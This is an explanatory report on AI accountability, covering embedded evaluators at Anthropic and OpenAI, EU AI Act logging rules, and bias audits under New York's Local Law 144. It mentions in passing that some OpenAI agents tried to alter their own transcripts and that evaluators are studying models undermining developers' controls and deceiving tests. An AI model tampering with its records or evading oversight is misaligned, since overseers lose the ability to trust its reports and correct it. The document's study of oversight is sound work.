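The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates transportation accidents in the United States and can subpoena evidence. It lets manufacturers and airlines help, on the agency's terms. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in 2024, Boeing discussed the unfinished investigation with reporters, so the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information it was gathering. In the OpenAI investigation, the company controlled what the investigators received.

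US aviation law also addresses METR's worry about discouraging cooperation. It forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio, though the agency can publish a transcript of the relevant parts, and it keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies and crews cannot refuse an investigation, but these protections give them less reason to fear one.

AI developers could copy this legal arrangement more easily than the device. The meaning of a chain of thought is open to dispute, whereas a speed reading has a known physical meaning. Some of OpenAI's agents also tried to alter their transcripts, which an aircraft does not do to its recorder. And the Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks, while an airliner crash is obvious.

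A flight recorder also covers only the flight. The panel came off the 737 because factory workers had refitted it without its bolts, and Boeing had no record of that work. For an AI system, the equivalent of the factory work is training, which may have ended months before the incident. An AI flight recorder that covered only the agent's run would have captured the whole July attack but would not have explained its origin.

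### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American securities regulators collect records from the whole market continuously, not only after an accident. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an account of this "flash crash", partly because each market kept its own records. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

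Brokers and exchanges must report every order in US shares and options to a central database by the next morning, along with every change, cancellation, transfer and trade that follows from it. The SEC and the self-regulatory bodies can search the database for regulatory purposes, but competitors and the public cannot. Regulators don't need a broker's permission to find out who was selling at a particular time.

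This was slow and expensive to build. Brokers did not start reporting until 2020. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost the industry $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year to run, and by 2025 the central database alone had an annual budget of about $250 million. The firms have fought over the costs, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for dividing them. Critics also objected on privacy grounds to a government-supervised database of what ordinary people buy and sell, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring firms to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

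A similar trail for all AI agents would be much harder to design. An order has a price, a quantity and a time, and every broker means the same thing by "cancel". An agent's tool call might change a spreadsheet, send an email or start another agent. Trades also have two sides, so regulators can compare both reports, but an agent working inside its developer's own systems often has no counterparty. The existing trail records who placed an order and when, but not why, so a version for agents would explain the causes of their actions no better than an ordinary log.

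Inspection of lending decisions might work in two stages. A financial regulator could require lenders to report each application, the outcome, the stated reasons and the version of the AI agent used. If the reports showed unusually many refusals in one district, the regulator could ask only the lenders concerned for their full logs.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Even that limited reporting would expose people's financial affairs to more readers. An auditor who checks 500 refusals against their files sees 500 people's debts. The lender can reduce the intrusion by removing names, or by running the auditor's search itself and giving her only the totals. But if she can't see any files, she has to trust that the lender ran the search properly. As a workable compromise, she could choose 20 cases at random after the search and check them in full on the lender's premises.

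Trade secrets are harder to handle, because a developer's most valuable information may also be the most relevant to safety. The Indian Express reports that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a competitor would like details of the looped design that Fortune attributed to GPT-6 Astra, and an evaluator would need the same details to judge how much of the model's reasoning might never appear as text.

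Developers also fear that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. One measure under discussion would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which seems reasonable. Another would have company employees watch the evaluators as they work. This would protect secrets but discourage frank conversation, since an engineer is less likely to describe a concealed failure in front of a colleague.

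Security matters most for weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Casper and colleagues suggest combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could send tests to the company's computers and get back the results without holding a copy of the weights. Transcripts of a successful attack also need protection, since readers may learn from them how to repeat it.

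Most of these are much stronger reasons to restrict what an auditor may publish or take away than to restrict what she may look at. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so it matters who chose and paid her.

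### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation but has no rules for conducting it.

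The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, a condition Accenture would not meet.

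Control over publication was the main dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control, two people told Reuters for an article in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By mid-October Anthropic had agreed terms with METR that gave Anthropic no veto, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The most detailed terms are for METR at Anthropic, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and for Apollo at OpenAI, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

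| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only authorised staff, and OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
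| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms come fairly close to what Amodei promised, except on architecture, and are the best Anthropic offers. Its other partnerships are at an earlier stage, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

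OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, now the founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

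Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in June, Apollo might be able to establish this from a gap in the monitor's log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also means that staff are most useful for telling Apollo where to look, and that Apollo still needs the logs as proof.

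The work OpenAI has agreed to is nevertheless substantial. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far (training in which a model earns rewards for its results), with access to intermediate versions of the model and records of its behaviour. In August, METR could not study training at all. Apollo will look at whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, which is a fair reading of the terms.

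Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement, warned that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The published terms do not oblige either company to delay or change a model because of an evaluator's findings.

A court can impose different terms. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, a judge will decide which records OpenAI must hand over, and those could include the Slack messages that its assessors are not allowed to read.

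## What laws require to be recorded

A court can order a company to hand over only the records it has kept. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains some of the most detailed rules on which records companies must keep, but most of those rules have yet to take effect. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full Act with the changes marked.

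Suppose the lender is in the EU and bought its agent from a software company, so the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A provider can sometimes avoid this classification, for example by showing that its system performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. An agent that judges whether someone will repay a loan almost certainly profiles people.

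### What the two companies must keep

These are the Act's main duties for the loan agent, with the dates on which they start to apply to credit systems.

| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 18 | Provider | Write technical documentation before release and keep it for ten years | 2 December 2027 |
| 12, 19 | Provider | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
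| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Provider | Report and investigate serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person it affects | 2 August 2026 |

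The technical documentation must cover the system's general logic, its software versions, the hardware it should run on, and how its components feed into one another. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. An inspector could learn from this which steps the agent goes through, but nothing about the woman's application, because, as Mahale points out, the documentation describes the pipeline in general and the provider completes it before anyone applies for a loan.

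Logs come closer to recording individual decisions. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after release, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

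Each company is required to keep only the logs under its control. If the software company rents its language model from another firm and a credit bureau runs the scoring tool, the trajectory may be split among them, with no one holding all of it. An authority that asks the software company for logs under Article 21 will then get only that company's part. For a regulated bank, the authority would usually be the national financial supervisor, which knows how to read a loan file but may never have examined an agent's log.

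### A right to an explanation before a duty to log

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a lender refuses someone a loan on this basis, and she believes the refusal harmed her fundamental rights, she can ask the lender to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

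Mahale argues that the Article 86 right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before anyone has a duty under the Act to keep the logs that might support an explanation. The dates are correct, because the Omnibus postponed the parts of the Act that contain Articles 11 to 26 but did not postpone Article 86.

The position is less certain because the article that classifies systems as high-risk has also been postponed, so a lender could argue that its agent is not legally high-risk until December 2027. The woman could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that the legislature chose not to postpone her right.

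Article 111 may be a bigger obstacle for her. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the postponed rules begin to apply only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this exempts the lender from Article 86 and the logging rules for as long as it keeps the same design. A lender that put its agent into service in November 2027 might never have to log anything under the Act, although replacing the language model could well count as a significant change. Agents that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

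If Article 86 does apply, the lender could probably satisfy it without much causal evidence. It might write: "An AI agent assessed your application and refused it automatically. Your score was 580 and our cut-off is 600. Existing debt lowered your score." This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but leaves open whether she would have got the loan without the debt. Mahale accepts that the article doesn't require anyone to identify the component responsible, and notes that it places no duty on the provider, which usually knows most about how the agent works.

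Data protection law may entitle people to a fuller explanation than Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In one case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation. It suggested that the company could instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

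This is close to the question the woman wants answered. The ruling doesn't specify what lenders must log, but a lender that has overwritten her old file will struggle to answer her. The duty to explain may therefore give lenders a practical reason to keep such files, even before the AI Act requires any logs.

### Who decides what goes into a log

The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera images. Its logs must record:

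- when each use started and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- who checked the result.

Mahale is right that nothing comparable exists for credit, so no article explicitly requires the loan agent's log to include the date of a file or the figures sent to the scoring tool. Mahale also notes that the Act's provisions on documentation and logging for high-risk systems don't contain the words "agent" or "orchestration". They use the word "step" only for steps in developing a system.

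Defenders of the Act can reply that a fixed list would have been a mistake, because the same article has to work for software that marks exams, sorts emergency calls and assesses asylum claims, and a list written in 2024 would already be out of date for agents. They can also argue that the three purposes require more detailed logs than they seem to. Risks under the Act include risks to fundamental rights, and a provider can hardly detect that its agent relies on outdated debts if the log omits the dates. On this reading, a log with only four timestamps would fail Article 12, and technical standards would settle the details.

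For many products, EU law states what the product must achieve, and European standards bodies work out how. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider can choose another method, but must then describe it in detail in its technical documentation.

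Mahale objects that this arrangement is circular for logs, because the Act leaves their content to a standard and the Commission's request for that standard refers back to the Act. The request, made to the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec in June 2025, specified the record-keeping standard in only two sentences, which told them to cover all the elements of Article 12.

The circular wording isn't a defect in itself, because the engineers on a standards committee normally supply the detail, but the arrangement depends on their doing so in time. The Commission first requested standards in 2023, based on a proposal for the Act rather than the final text, and had to replace that request two years later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

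According to Mahale, the European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for comments until 20 August 2026, and drafts at this stage are not public. The committee still has to address the comments before it can publish a final version, and the Commission would then have to list the standard. Mahale found no listed standard under the Act in September 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

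An international project, ISO/IEC 24970, also concerns logging by AI systems. Following it would give a provider the legal presumption only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission listed it. Even without the presumption, the lender could write the standard into its contract with the software company to require better logs than the Act does.

If prEN 18229-1 requires a record of what each component received and returned, most of Mahale's second objection will no longer apply to providers that use the standard. If the standard only repeats the three purposes in more technical language, each provider will decide for itself how much detail is enough, and authorities will have to challenge bad choices one at a time.

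### Ten years and six months

Mahale's third objection is that the provider must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after release but can delete a log of its decisions after six months if that period suits the system's purpose. Suppose the woman discovers the mistake seven months after the refusal, when another lender shows her a current credit report. The lender that refused her might be able to show an inspector a diagram of the agent but not a record of what the agent read about her.

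Six months is only the minimum. The period must be appropriate to the system's purpose, and a lender whose customers can bring claims for several years would find it hard to justify deleting everything after six months. Financial institutions must also keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law requires, which can mean a longer period. The gap is therefore likely to be widest for software companies that aren't financial institutions and hold parts of a trajectory the lender never receives.

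Mahale would require companies to keep logs for as long as they keep the documentation. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would hold the details of a million applications by the tenth year, including each applicant's debts. Data protection law generally tells companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it. A better rule might require companies to keep logs for as long as an applicant can still challenge the decision, and longer if she does. This would have preserved the woman's file without keeping everyone else's for a decade.

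### Monitoring, incidents and tests

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, so it can check whether the system still complies. Most of this data will be aggregate. A regulated bank can meet some of these duties through procedures it already has. The Act treats a bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance as having met its duty as a deployer to monitor the agent. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but those rules weren't written with agents in mind.

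The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus requires the Commission only to issue guidance that includes a template, and extends the deadline to 2 September 2027.

Article 73 is one of the few places where the Act explicitly mentions causation. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

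The causal link is between the system as a whole and the harm, so the provider can report the harm without knowing which step caused it. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. If the software company suspects that its agent refuses women more often than similar men, it should keep an untouched copy of the agent before its engineers start experimenting. The copy can be tested later, but the article doesn't list any records that the company should already have.

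From December 2027, Article 20 will also require a provider that learns of a risk to investigate its causes immediately, even if no serious incident has occurred. This could matter more for loans, because many lending faults may not count as serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination by sex would probably qualify, but a single refusal based on an outdated debt might not.

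Authorities can test a system as well as examine its records. If the documents don't show whether a system has breached fundamental rights law, Article 77 lets a national equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. The authority could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. This would provide causal evidence about how the agent treats men and women without requiring a log of past decisions, but it would not show why the agent refused a particular woman's application.

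### American rules on credit and frontier models

If the lender were American, the most useful record-keeping rule for the woman would be Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. For consumer loans, the lender must also keep the application, the reasons it gave and any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application, generally for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision.

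That last category should cover the file as the agent read it, including the old debt. It plausibly also covers the figures that the language model passed to the scoring tool. A lender that kept only the corrected file would therefore have lost evidence that the rule requires it to keep. The rule can cover these records without mentioning AI because it applies to the information behind a decision, whatever the technology. It doesn't require the lender to record software versions or the order of the agent's steps, so an engineer might have the right file but be unable to reproduce how the system processed it.

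Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have different requirements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. This could help officials learn quickly about an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The Act gives no rights to someone whose lender uses an agent built on one of these models. Developers also write incident reports after the event, from whatever logs they kept.

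The White House accord of September 2026 also concerns developers, but it is voluntary, so a company that kept poor records would at most break a promise.

California legislators have considered regulating who audits AI systems and certifies their developers. An early version of SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and an early version of AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. Measures like these could keep out incompetent or compromised auditors, but they would not give a competent auditor more to examine, because registering auditors doesn't change what is recorded in a system's logs.

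### Whether any of these records would show a cause

The AI Act's documentation and logging duties guarantee only what Mahale calls L0, a record sufficient to monitor a system as a whole. A provider could comply even if its logs didn't allow anyone to reconstruct a single refusal, though a careful provider could keep a much better record.

A combination of rules might support a simpler kind of causal evidence. Suppose a lender had to keep the original file, as Regulation B requires, and a list of software versions, as the AI Act's documentation rules require. If it also had working copies of those versions, its engineers could run the agent repeatedly on the woman's file, with and without the debt, and tell her how it generally treated the file in each case. But neither rule requires the lender to keep working copies in case an applicant complains.

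The EU rules, Regulation B, the RAISE Act and the accord do not require anyone to record the random numbers from the original run either. The engineers would usually need those numbers to establish what would have happened on that occasion.

The Commission could encourage better records without new legislation. Mahale suggests that the monitoring plan is a good place to ask for most of what an exact replay needs. The Commission could include these requests in the template it must provide by September 2027, three months before the logging duty begins. The template would be guidance, so it would not bind providers. It also could not extend the six-month minimum or make one company responsible for the whole trajectory, because those changes would require the legislature to amend the Act again.

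## How compliance documents differ from evidence of behaviour

If the software company fills in the Commission's template, its monitoring plan will read the same whether or not anyone carries it out. The plan is a compliance document, a document stating that a required process, policy or control exists. Evidence of behaviour shows what a system did on a particular occasion, and could have shown that the system failed.

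Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that 1 per cent of the lender's refusals rest on outdated files and that none do. She first reads a policy that requires fresh files. If lenders with and without this fault are equally likely to have such a policy, she has no reason to change her mind. She then checks 300 random refusals and finds no outdated files. With a fault rate of 1 per cent, that would happen about 5 per cent of the time, so the odds are now about 20 to 1 that the lender doesn't have the fault.

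An inspector can learn a little from a lender's policy, because careful lenders are more likely to write one. But once a law requires every lender to have the policy, careless lenders write it too, and the inspector learns almost nothing from it.

### Five items from the loan agent's file

| Item | What it can establish | What it leaves open about the woman's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk policy | The lender has a rule that files must be fresh | Whether anyone followed the rule |
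| Model card | How the language model did in tests before release | How it read her file |
| Management-system certificate | An outside body examined how the lender organises its AI work | Whether any decision was right |
| Bias-audit summary | How often the agent refused different groups | Why it refused her |
| Replayable trajectory | What the agent read and did, and what it would have done with another file | Whether other applicants had the same problem |

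Only the policy is purely a compliance document. The test results in a model card are evidence of how the system behaves on the developer's test questions. The certificate might be based on a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. The certifier may have sampled some real records, but a reader of the certificate usually can't see which. The trajectory is the best evidence about the woman's case, provided the software that wrote it recorded events accurately.

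A simple test can provide evidence of behaviour. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering only in German. The app gave her 6 out of 9 for English. One such test can't measure how often the app is wrong, but it shows that the app can give a respectable English score to answers in another language.

Controls that depend on people need tests too. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), checklists may work for some requirements, such as adequate documentation, but traditional methods cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective. The lender could tick a box because its loan officers have a button for overruling the agent, but to learn whether they notice the agent's mistakes, it would have to plant some and check whether the officers catch them.

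### Why auditors came to check controls

Auditors can't recheck every transaction of a large company, so they examine the company's own checks and, if those work, recheck fewer transactions themselves. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that this practice had changed what auditors examine. In Britain in the 1980s and early 1990s, audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Power called this the "control of control".

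At the lender, the change might go like this:

1. An auditor compares refusals with fresh files.
2. There are too many refusals, so the lender adopts a procedure for checking files, and the auditor examines the procedure.
3. The lender writes the procedure down so that she has something to examine.
4. She confirms that the document exists, is up to date and has a signature.

By the fourth step, she no longer looks at any refusals. Power described two ways such audits go wrong. In decoupling, a compliance office produces the paperwork while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, the audit changes the work itself, as when loan officers spend so long recording their reviews that they have little time to read the files.

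*The Audit Society* argues from cases and does not measure how often audits fail. Its argument also does not imply that auditors should ignore controls. If an auditor feeds 20 outdated files into a test copy of the lender's system and the age check stops all 20, she has good evidence of how the check behaves. She would not have that evidence if she had only read a description of the check.

In a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a harmful AI system look acceptable, much as greenwashing does for polluters. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues mention the risk that auditors will pick whichever data or models give the most flattering result.

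### Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Because the summaries are public, outsiders can check some of the results.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and under the city's guidance employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

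For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for these documents in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

It would be easy to conclude that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law, but the study can't show that any particular employer did. An employer with nothing on its website might:

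- use no automated tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit that it chose not to publish;
- send its notices by email or post;
- have published the documents where the students couldn't find them.

Some of these are breaches and others are legal. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it above every other criterion or lets it override other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and a job seeker can't tell which one she is dealing with. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

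The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city. The students also searched only a few months after the law took effect. But a larger or later search still would not show how many employers the law covers.

### What the published audits measured

Nearly all the impact ratios in the audits that employers published were favourable. Wright and colleagues counted nine below 0.8 out of 386, though elsewhere they put the share above 0.8 at 96 per cent, which would mean about fifteen below it. One likely reason so few were low is that employers held back the bad audits. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search.

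Employers have a legal reason to do this, since a low ratio can help someone suing them for discrimination. That incentive may have grown in December 2025, when New York State expressly wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to include the audit in the 53 per cent.

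More seriously, they found that some audits had little to do with how the tools behaved. The law lets auditors use invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In some of these, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could not have revealed a biased tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect.

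Missing data made even the genuine figures uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

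Suppose 20 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio about 0.67. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, which is close to a worst case. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked these data for the vast majority of applicants.

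### What official reviews found

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies. These breaches are unconfirmed, but the gap suggests that the department had read the documents without testing them.

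The comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline with invented complaints. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A written complaints procedure would not have revealed these failures. The failures also made the very low number of complaints poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

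The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, though their account of the calls matches DLA Piper's.

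The department has since expanded its capacity to investigate, announcing in September 2026 an analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report which tools they use, as City & State (2026) reported in August. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut drew on Local Law 144 for a law that applies from October 2027 but left out the bias audit, so its employers will only have to give notice. Omitting the audit avoids misleading audit results but gives regulators no figures.

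Mandatory audits can work better than this. In a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a new system in which a central fund paid the auditors and other inspectors rechecked some of the auditors' pollution readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the rechecks contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a hiring decision.

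### The Delve allegations

In New York, the main problem was that audits measured too little. The accusations against Delve, an American startup that automates compliance work, are about audits that may not have taken place. Delve's customers wanted documents such as SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, and ISO 27001 certificates, which cover how a company manages information security.

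In March 2026, the anonymous author DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve*, which accused the company of the same name of faking evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the claim that customers went to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), a less established source, adds that the alleged fabrications included minutes of board meetings that never happened. It also describes a leaked spreadsheet of draft reports, in which 99.8 per cent of the SOC 2 reports supposedly shared the same text, including the grammatical errors.

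Delve denies faking audits. It says independent auditors issue the final reports and that it supplies templates, as other compliance platforms do. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed a malicious attacker who had stolen and misrepresented company data. He also apologised to customers, offered them free new audits, and said the company "grew too fast". Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. The press coverage from that spring reports no finding by a court or regulator, and neither the apology nor the investor's departure proves fabrication.

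The shared text is weaker evidence than it looks, because two companies that use the same password system could reasonably describe it in the same words. Identical test results from hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain. The best way to settle the matter would be to look outside the reports, for example at whether a customer's access records show that an auditor opened the files she claimed to have sampled.

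A genuine SOC 2 report can contain evidence of behaviour. One common type covers how controls worked over several months and lists the auditor's tests, but a customer can't tell from the document whether anyone ran those tests. If the lender's software supplier presents such a report, the lender could pick one test and ask to see its records. IANS warns that if the certifications are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

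### A proof drill for one application

Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a more systematic version of that request in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). In a proof drill, an organisation must produce the complete record of one real case on demand, within a set time and in a form an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses, adjusted to the risk.

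Suppose an examiner asks at 9 a.m. on Monday for the record of the woman's application, number 4471, which the lender refused. The lender has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to assemble four things.

| Part of the record | What it must contain | What the lender finds |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The input, output, action and any human changes, with times | The retrieval, the figures, the score of 580 and the refusal |
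| The system in force | Versions, instructions, settings and approvals | The agent's version, the cut-off of 600 and the manager who approved it |
| What the decision relied on | The key inputs and where they came from | A reference to her file, but only the corrected version |
| Who was responsible | The owner, the checks, monitoring figures and reasons for later changes | A named manager and that week's refusal rate |

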